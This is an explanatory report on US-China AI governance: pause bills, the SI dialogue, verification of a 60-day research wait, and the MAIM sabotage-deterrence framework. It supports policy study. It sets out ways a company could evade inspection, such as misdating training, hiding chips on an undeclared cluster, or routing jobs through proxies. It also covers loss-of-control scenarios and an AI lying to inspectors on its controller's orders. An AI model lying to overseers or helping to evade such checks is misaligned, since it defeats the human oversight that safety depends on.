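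Support for such measures grew in November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says "it can't wait until 2027". Congress probably won't pass a pause before then. Bills it hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, expire, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could veto the bill if it passed, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Even if enacted, the law would bind only companies under American jurisdiction.

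In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a milder measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. The government would learn about each model's dangers, but a company could still use a model in its own research while it waited for the results, unless officials counted internal use as deployment.

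### What Beijing wants

Xi has spoken about control more often than Trump has. At the White House in September, he said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". According to the Los Angeles Times, an American official thought this reflected growing concern inside China that neither government could contain the technology.

Chinese policy also aims to spread AI quickly. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are compatible with a limit on research, since a country can put existing models into more factories and offices without building better ones. A government that cares most about adoption might give up less by accepting a limit than one that cares most about having the best model.

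In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning of an intelligence explosion. Officials read the journal for guidance on the Party's thinking, so the warning suggests that the idea has reached well beyond Chinese AI researchers. The article is not an offer to negotiate, and other writing from the same publisher suggests that the Party, though concerned, is far from supporting a pause.

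In July, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the attack on Hugging Face (钟, 2026). 钟 treats loss of control as a real risk and asks leading companies to develop AI cautiously. 钟 argues that agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that companies should be able to trace what the agents did. But 钟 firmly rejects giving up AI development in response, and calls for faster governance alongside it. 钟 also objects to countries that put their own security above everyone else's, a complaint Chinese officials often make about American export controls.

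Outside the government, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), a Chinese newspaper commentary, proposes rules that sort AI-driven research into five levels. Ordinary coding help would face no extra restrictions. A company whose AI did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The rules would in principle forbid unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement, and would require joint international evaluation of any experiments with it.

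Chinese companies are trying to automate their research. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a September paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. Their plan starts with an AI carrying out improvements that people have designed and ends with an AI that keeps refining the methods it uses to improve itself. The researchers want strict safeguards and give no timetable. The same month, Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

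Trump suspects that China talks about safety to hold back the United States. China does have a selfish reason to want limits. If automated research makes leads grow, the country that is behind will fall further behind each year the race continues. But a joint limit could also freeze the American lead, so China wouldn't get everything it wanted. Self-interest isn't a reason to dismiss the Chinese position, because a promise that serves the country making it is more likely to last.

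### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

Officials from both countries discussed AI just before the September summit, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this their first AI dialogue, although the two countries had held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

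The summit then produced two agreements. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI). The countries established an SI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

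The channel could help if an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese computers, because Washington could explain before Beijing took it for an attack. But the announcement gave no starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement also did not specify which incidents count or what information each side will share. On November 19, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the governments still had to settle the details.

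Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen, for about an hour. At a White House press conference the next day, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that on NBC he spoke of at least minimal guardrails and, when asked what that meant, said they hadn't gone into definitions.

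The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article doesn't mention guardrails or regulations, and it reports no remark by Trump on AI.

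Bessent described a more specific understanding, that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. A narrower agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024 is better documented. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that China's official summary made the same point.

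Both accounts of the Shenzhen meeting may be accurate, because two leaders can agree that some guardrails would be good without choosing any. Trump also told the wider summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he may not have had an international rule in mind. Even a written promise about military decisions would govern how armies use AI and leave companies free to automate their research.

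Trump and Xi may be able to add something soon. They are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

### What would an inspector have to see?

Outsiders can't see what a company tells its AI to do, so inspectors would have to look for what the research requires, such as chips, electricity, running programs and people who know about it.

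A model that writes software for a bank uses the same chips, and roughly as much power, as a model that writes software for training its successor. Large training runs are easier to recognise because they tie up thousands of closely connected chips for weeks. But much AI-driven research consists of running a finished model, which is also how a company serves its customers.

To show that a company was keeping to a limit, an inspector would need to know where its chips were, which models were running on them and what those models were doing. Each of the main verification methods provides part of this information.

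| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Large hidden sites, and chips missing from the records | What the chips are doing, and small hidden sites | Partly usable now |
| Records of workloads | Undeclared training, or a model other than the declared one | Why somebody ran a job, and chips without records | Mostly research prototypes |
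| Inspectors | False declarations and gaps in records | Anything the company can keep from them | In use at some American companies, but not between rival states |
| Whistleblowers | Secret orders and the reasons for them | Projects that very few people know about | Some legal protection at home, little across borders |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they require. A state can use satellites and energy data without its rival's permission, but it needs consent to inspect a data centre. Automatic reporting by the chips would require suitable hardware.

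Counting works best for large sites. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

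Sales records could reveal smaller clusters, because very few factories can make advanced chips. But these records don't show where smuggled chips end up. China would also have to open the production records of its own chipmakers, such as Huawei.

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Such software can show that a chip hasn't left the country, but not what the chip is computing.

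To check what a company's chips have been training, inspectors need records of the chips' workloads. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, which is a short code computed from the model's data that changes if the data changes. The company keeps a detailed account of each training run. Inspectors pick some chips at random, repeat parts of the declared runs and check that they get the saved fingerprints. If a chip holds a fingerprint that no declared run can explain, the company has been training a model it did not declare.

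Checking a finished model is harder because rounding in the chips can make two correct runs give slightly different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that repeats a job using the same random choices and measures how far the two outputs diverge. In tests, the method could tell a heavily compressed copy of a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. An inspector could use something similar to check a company's claim that a job ran on last year's model, but the result wouldn't show who wanted the job done or why.

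These checks assume complete records, but the company controls the computers that keep them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes several largely independent layers of checking. Some rely on security features built into chips, others on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest on people. Separate devices would help because China has little reason to trust Nvidia's security features, and the United States has little reason to trust Huawei's. The report concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

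Inspectors have a good record in arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could count the missiles that came out without learning how to build them. But an inspector who reads AI research logs learns the methods in them. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's public assessment, and it would presumably be even less willing to show that evidence to a Chinese official.

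A sealed computer that both governments have examined could read each side's private records and report only whether they show compliance. Each side would have to believe that the computer has no hidden means of spying and that the records are genuine. Providing that assurance is among the hardest unsolved parts of verification, and progress on it would ease the secrecy concerns that make inspection so unattractive to the leader.

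Whistleblowers can reveal a company's intentions, which the other methods cannot. An engineer who hears a manager order forbidden research doesn't need to infer it from power use. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. But a report to American regulators does not itself inform the Chinese government, and a Chinese engineer who told a foreign government about a secret project could be prosecuted for spying. A treaty could give employees in both countries a legal right to contact a joint inspectorate.

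Automating AI research would weaken checks that rely on staff to reveal secret projects. Such a project used to need hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. If AI does most of the work, a few executives may be enough to run one. Inspectors could also question the AI, but an AI that obeys whoever controls it could lie if ordered to.

### Checking a 60-day wait

An example shows how these methods would work together. Suppose both countries adopt by treaty a waiting period of 60 days, the lower end of what Amodei proposed for American law. During that period, a developer may sell a new model to customers but may not use it to improve later models. An American company finishes training a model on March 1, 2027, so its waiting period lasts until April 30. Chinese officials suspect that the company is using the model to improve later ones before then.

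They first have to know that the model exists. With good chip records and power data, they could probably tell that a very large training run had taken place. It would be harder to tell when it ended, because companies keep training a model in stages. If this company declared an early version finished on February 1 and described everything afterwards as minor updates, its wait would end on April 2, only 32 days after it finished the final version.

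Registering a fingerprint of the final model would prevent this trick, provided the treaty said that substantial further training restarts the clock. Somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial. A fingerprint changes completely when a company alters a single number in the model, so it doesn't show whether the change was a small repair or a major improvement.

During the 60 days, the company's data centres would be busy with the new model, mostly doing legal work. Satellites and power meters couldn't distinguish this work from forbidden research, which might use a tiny share of the computing power. Chan and colleagues' figures for OpenAI imply that 10,000 research tasks a day, each up to eight hours long, would use 5 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of what OpenAI's computers can generate.

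The research would also need computing power for experiments, often far more than the agents use. But the company may continue its research with the older model, which also needs experiments, so it could let the new model choose the experiments and record them as the older model's work.

Random checks could catch this if the records were complete. If one job in 2,000 breaks the rule and all jobs are the same size, an inspector who examines 6,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the inspector recognises only one forbidden job in ten, the same chance requires examining 60,000. Forbidden jobs would be hard to recognise because customers who build their own AI also ask the new model to improve training programs, and the company could send its forbidden requests through a friendly start-up's account.

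It could also copy the new model to an undeclared cluster. If each chip there produced 200 tokens a second, about 290 chips could generate the 5 billion tokens a day. They would draw roughly 400 kilowatts, too little to detect by satellite. Inspectors would have to rely on chip accounting to show that 290 chips were missing, or on somebody who knew about the cluster to report it.

An exemption for safety work, like the one in Anthropic's own waiting period, would give a company another way to hide prohibited research. Chinese officials would have to examine the new model's results to judge whether the model had been studying deception or improving the next model's training. The company could reasonably object that safety research contains secrets too.

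Chinese officials would have to catch a breach quickly to prevent anything. On April 30 the forbidden work becomes legal, and any later sign of the new model's influence has an innocent explanation. If the next model arrives surprisingly early, the company may have cheated or just had a good idea. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, slow detection can make pacing impossible to sustain even when everyone prefers it. Spies might learn of a breach sooner, but officials could be reluctant to reveal how they knew.

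The United States would face most of the same problems in checking a Chinese company. It would have fewer chips to account for, but less public information and perhaps fewer people willing to talk. Chinese developers often let anyone download their models, which would help inspectors examine a model after its release but wouldn't show what the developer had done with it in the preceding weeks.

Gaps in verification matter less if cheating gains little. Using the new model throughout the 60 days would save the company about 5.5 days if the model made research 10% faster, and 30 days if it doubled the speed, by the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's 14-day wait. A country with a seven-month lead might accept a modest risk of losing 5.5 days from time to time. But if new models came every three months and each doubled research speed, cheating every time would gain about 120 days in a year.

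### Simpler limits, larger stakes

The wait would be much easier to check if the treaty banned all use of a new model for 60 days. Inspectors wouldn't need to know the purpose of a job, because any job on the new model would be a breach. But companies would lose two months of sales from each model, and safety researchers would lose two months of study unless the treaty exempted them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch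 AI estimates GPT-4 needed in 2022.

Inspectors could look for large training runs without judging why a company had started them. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, since better methods would eventually let someone build dangerous AI below the cap. This restriction would be much harder to enforce, because a few people can work out a better method without a data centre. Registering every cluster of more than 16 chips would also be an enormous task, and might require intrusive searches.

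People who think a 60-day wait is too weak may still consider such a treaty worth the trouble. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because scientists can't reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams reports both criticisms. A cap on training would avoid the need for such judgements, but it would also forbid many harmless models.

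A tighter limit also makes cheating more rewarding. A country that secretly continued while everyone else had stopped could gain years, so both governments would want far better evidence than they would need for a 60-day wait. Before agreeing to any limit, they could practise by declaring their largest data centres to each other and testing monitoring devices on a few of them. Trump would still have to let China see more than he wanted to in September, and China would have to let the United States see more too.

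## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and what is it meant to deter?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A treaty on AI research would need both governments to sign it and let each other check compliance, but MAIM could begin without either step. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

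Hendrycks and his co-authors reject three other policies. The first is to leave AI companies unrestricted. The second is a voluntary moratorium, which they think would fail because armies want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. The third is a government project to build superintelligence before anyone else. They think China would not wait passively for such a project to finish. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of this kind and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

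*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence between the great powers with two other efforts. States would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they would compete in less dangerous ways, such as by making chips and drones.

### A threat whether it succeeds or fails

Suppose country A tries to build superintelligence before its rivals do. If A loses control of what it builds, everyone is in danger. If A keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project, whichever outcome they expect.

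A could promise to use its superintelligence peacefully, but B would be staking its survival on that promise. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would hardly be reassured by such a promise from the United States.

The argument leaves out a third possibility, that A could spend a fortune on the project and end up with AI only somewhat better than its rivals have. B's reason to act is therefore only as strong as its belief that the project could go very well or very badly.

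Fear of a rival's growth is an old cause of conflict. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on states growing at different speeds. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the United States came to tolerate it. These examples show that states are tempted to act early, but they are poor evidence that states usually do.

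### Why intelligence recursion is the trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without people. They distinguish it from research in which AI assists human scientists.

To show how powerful this could be, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies. That would be equivalent to a million researchers, but research would not go a million times faster, because they would all need chips for their experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. On that assumption, a rival that started seven months behind would be about five years behind after six months.

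That lead could let a state dominate its rivals, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this research is also where people are most likely to lose control of AI. They expect loss of control by default if a state runs a recursion at full speed. Today's safeguards are only moderately reliable, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Thorough human review would help, but it would slow the research to human speed, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

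Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with a decision during the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the danger below that level, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. Unlike the physicists, these officials would have no comparable method for estimating the chance of losing control of a recursion, so a government could easily persuade itself that the risk was small.

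Other dangerous abilities would give a great power less reason to attack than a recursion would. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says that if an AI is as good as an expert virologist, the main worry is that terrorists will get hold of it, and the great powers share an interest in preventing that. An AI that could locate nuclear submarines would be more destabilising. A recursion stands out because it might produce many such breakthroughs at once.

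"AGI" would be a poor trigger because AI gains different abilities at different times. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI might automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes, so two governments could disagree for years about whether one of them had built AGI.

By Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, Anthropic had not started a recursion when METR examined it in autumn 2026, because human researchers were still in control. But the share of research that AI leads can rise a little every month, with no obvious moment when people stop doing it. They say most frontier companies are planning for a recursion.

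The United States could well be the first state to face the threat of sabotage. American companies lead at the frontier, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence. American readers who see MAIM as a way to restrain China may overlook that it would also let China restrain the United States.

### From espionage to strikes

The threatened responses form what strategists call an escalation ladder. The mildest is espionage, which only lets a state learn what its rival is doing. Covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres are progressively more severe. At the top, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

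Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes on AI projects would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their ability to disrupt those projects by cyberattack instead. They also doubt that a state could protect its project from every kind of attack, because data centres for frontier AI are enormous. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

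A standoff like this could easily turn into a war by mistake, so they propose several measures to steady it:

- **Explain the ladder in advance.** If each side knows what the other might do and why, it is less likely to mistake a limited act for the start of a war.
- **Build data centres far from cities.** The superpowers put missile silos in remote places for the same reason.
- **Agree not to fortify AI projects.** In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a country that felt safe behind a shield might be more willing to strike first.
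- **Let rivals look.** Inspections could show that a data centre serves ordinary customers. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory in a similar spirit.
- **Keep chips away from reckless actors.** Deterrence works poorly on a group that doesn't care about the consequences.

Inspection matters more for AI than it did for missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors would therefore have trouble telling forbidden research from ordinary work, as described earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could eventually inspect a site without revealing the site's secrets. They also mention off-switches that several states would jointly control.

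The advice against fortification conflicts with much of what American companies are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists, but they think keeping out a superpower is impractical and that trying would make the standoff less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that a regime based on sabotage needs security strong enough to stop AI spreading to non-state groups, but weak enough for states to see and disrupt each other's projects.

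Anthropic's recent security work, by contrast, makes its models harder to steal. That protects the American lead, which gives the US room to slow down. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage quietly, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and that this would be dangerously unstable. A government therefore can't fully secure its lead while leaving its projects vulnerable enough for threats of quiet sabotage to work.

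### Does the standoff already exist?

MAIM describes a situation in which great powers can already disable each other's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. It is also a recommendation that they turn this situation into an organised system, with warnings, inspections and known limits. Discussions of MAIM often conflate the two.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. It says in its abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in an appendix it says only that this kind of deterrence "may soon exist". Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, told Kevin Frazier in an interview that he was describing a situation the world might be in later. He did not think China had noticed the idea yet.

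The appendix also says that the paper does not advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities, and compares the paper to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, which analysed a threat without calling for war. This is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but the paper also advises states to get better at sabotage, which goes beyond analysis.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists what deterrence requires. States need red lines, which are limits that bring a response if crossed. They must be able to monitor these limits and must tell each other where they are. The state making the threat also needs the ability and the will to carry it out.

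States can probably already sabotage rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they say intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. It is harder to establish whether a government would carry out such an attack, because it may not know what it would do until the moment comes. Governments also have to deliberately set clear red lines and communicate them, because a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it.

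Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish more carefully between MAIM and the default, which they call "unstructured preemption". Under unstructured preemption, frightened states act early, perhaps on bad intelligence and without warning. MAIM is the more stable arrangement they hope to make out of it. They think the danger comes from building superintelligence, and that MAIM would make that danger more manageable.

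A government might agree that its rivals are tempted to sabotage its AI projects, but conclude that it should reassure them instead of preparing sabotage of its own. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative along these lines, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

MAIM might also lead governments to the kind of agreement they have so far avoided. Hendrycks and Khoja think states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. A state that fears sabotage has such a reason, because inspectors could show its rivals that there is nothing to attack. In September 2026, Trump did not want to open American AI to China, but he might see more value in inspections if they protected American data centres.

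### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), though the two work quite differently. Under MAD, neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Act to prevent** | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI, especially by intelligence recursion |
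| **Threat** | Devastation of the attacker's country | Loss of the AI project |
| **Timing** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the threat depends on** | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can watch and disrupt |
| **Does it matter who did it?** | Yes, since the victim has to know whom to strike | Not necessarily, since the project fails either way |
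| **Expected duration** | Indefinite | Some years |

Strategists call nuclear deterrence "deterrence by punishment". The attacker may achieve what it wanted, but it will suffer so much afterwards that the attack isn't worth it. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a state that its project will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

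A state can wait for a nuclear attack before retaliating, because an attack is hard to miss, but under MAIM it has to act on a forecast. If it waits until its rival clearly has a dominant AI, that AI may be able to prevent the sabotage. If it acts early, it may attack a project that was never going to threaten anyone. MAIM therefore requires much better information about a rival's intentions and progress than nuclear deterrence does.

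A government can more easily believe a rival's threat to disable a data centre than a threat to start a nuclear war. But it also has less to lose from the sabotage, so it may decide to take the risk.

MAIM is partly meant to protect nuclear deterrence and would not replace it. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack, as Rodriguez explains in introducing a podcast interview on the subject. A state that expected a rival's AI to take away that ability would have a strong motive to sabotage the AI project while it still could. The state's own nuclear weapons would also make the rival more hesitant to retaliate.

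In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argues that rational opponents who face each other repeatedly can reach stability, as Washington and Moscow did over time during the Cold War. He thinks the AI race is more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. MAIM's measures are meant to give rival governments time and information, but they would have to be in place before AI-driven research became too fast for those governments to follow.

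Even supporters of MAIM see it as temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. The standoff would slow both sides while it lasted, whereas a state in a race tries to slow only its rival.

### When would a state carry out the threat?

A simple rule helps to show what the threat depends on. It is an illustration that leaves a great deal out, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no such formula. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a fuller framework of the things that make preventive war more or less likely. Under the simple rule, a state sabotages its rival's project if

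*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the project will lead to disaster or domination, *H* is the harm either would cause, *s* is the chance that sabotage would prevent that harm, and *C* is the expected harm from retaliation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that country B thinks country A's project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster or domination, and counts either as a loss of 1,000. Sabotage would work half the time, so its expected benefit is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5, or 100. B thinks there is a 40% chance that A would retaliate and do 150 worth of damage, which is an expected loss of 60. B sabotages the project because the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss.

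Now suppose A has an instruction-following AGI and must decide whether to let it do AI research without limits. A is more confident than B that A will stay in control. Compared with holding back, A values an undisturbed project at 30, so it would go ahead if there were no threat. But if B sabotages the project successfully, A loses 40 in wasted money and damaged equipment. If the sabotage has a 50% chance of success, the project's expected value is 15 − 20, or −5. A then does better by ordering its AGI to hold back, even if A cares nothing for B's safety and doesn't fear losing control.

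The result depends on how well sabotage works. With the other numbers unchanged, there are three possibilities:

| Chance that sabotage works | What B would do | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Leave the project alone | Goes ahead |
| 30% to 43% | Sabotage it | Goes ahead anyway |
| Above 43% | Sabotage it | Holds back |

The middle row is the dangerous one because B thinks sabotage is worth trying and A thinks the project is worth the risk, so they end up in the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent. A weak threat can therefore be worse than none, which is one reason a country that improves its security without making itself invulnerable might increase the risk of an attack.

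The threat of sabotage also makes restraint safer for the country that holds back. Otherwise, that country has to worry that a rival will secretly continue and overtake it. If it can disable the rival's project, it doesn't need to stay ahead to protect itself. This reassurance could matter as much as the fear of being attacked, since many people who want to race say they do so only because losing would be too dangerous.

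All this assumes that B can tell whether A is holding back. Suppose it can't, and sabotages A's data centres in either case. If A still loses 40 when sabotage succeeds, holding back is worth −20 on average and going ahead is worth −5, so A would go ahead. The strategist Thomas Schelling made the general point in the 1960s that a threat to act if someone takes another step works only if they are also assured that stopping will keep them safe. A would therefore have to let B see enough to believe that A was holding back.

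A might not have to stop its research altogether. With these numbers, B leaves the project alone once it puts the chance of disaster or domination below 12%. A might bring B's estimate down that far by slowing down, keeping people in charge of each step, admitting inspectors and promising to share the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually end similarly, with several countries supervising a slow recursion and accepting only a very low risk of losing control.

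## Would the threat of sabotage hold back AI-driven AI research?

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that lets AI research run without limits should expect its rivals to disable the project. Critics soon questioned whether this threat would change anyone's behaviour. They included Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research institute RAND (*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*) and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Refining MAIM*). In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics.

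### Would a rival notice in time?

A state can't stop an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research) that it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that governments may watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a way of learning from less data could matter just as much and is far harder to see from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025. A foreign intelligence service would also have to watch at least a dozen American companies that are developing frontier models.

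Poor information could lead to mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and sabotage a project that threatened nobody. Or American spies might miss a powerful new kind of model until China had used it to pull ahead.

If recursions are rare, most alarms could be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a rival has started one, and that spies raise the alarm 80% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. In 1,000 situations there would be 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so if a government responded to every alarm with sabotage, about 70% of its attacks would hit a rival that hadn't started a recursion. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would reduce that to about 19%.

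Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. But they argue that developing superintelligence creates this problem whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would make it less severe. In the example, inspections would lower the false-alarm rate, but a state has to rely on spies until its rival lets inspectors in.

Abecassis worries that if a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months or years. The calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which the pace of research rises tenfold over about a year and a half, supports them. However, elsewhere in the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after starting research at machine speed. Both claims can be true if "shortly" means several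 months, but rivals would then have less time than the pair suggest in their reply.

Measuring how much a lab's research has sped up seems hard even for insiders. In 2026, METR needed about 11 weeks of inside access to estimate the speedup at Anthropic, and Anthropic itself had missed an earlier acceleration. A foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

Spying would not be equally hard for both sides, though. According to AI Frontiers, American AI companies are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. American companies are also ahead, so for now China has a greater need to spy and can do it more easily. The objection is therefore stronger against an American attempt to deter China than against a Chinese attempt to deter the United States.

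### A line that nobody visibly crosses

Even a government that could see all of a rival's AI research would have to decide when to sabotage it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling described a child who has been told to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No step is much worse than the one his parents have just tolerated. A company that automates its research a little more each month presents rival governments with the same problem, even if it doesn't mean to test them.

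Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, because a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors without people would clearly justify disruption. If that line came too late, inspections could help states agree on an earlier one. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also work without defining the word precisely.

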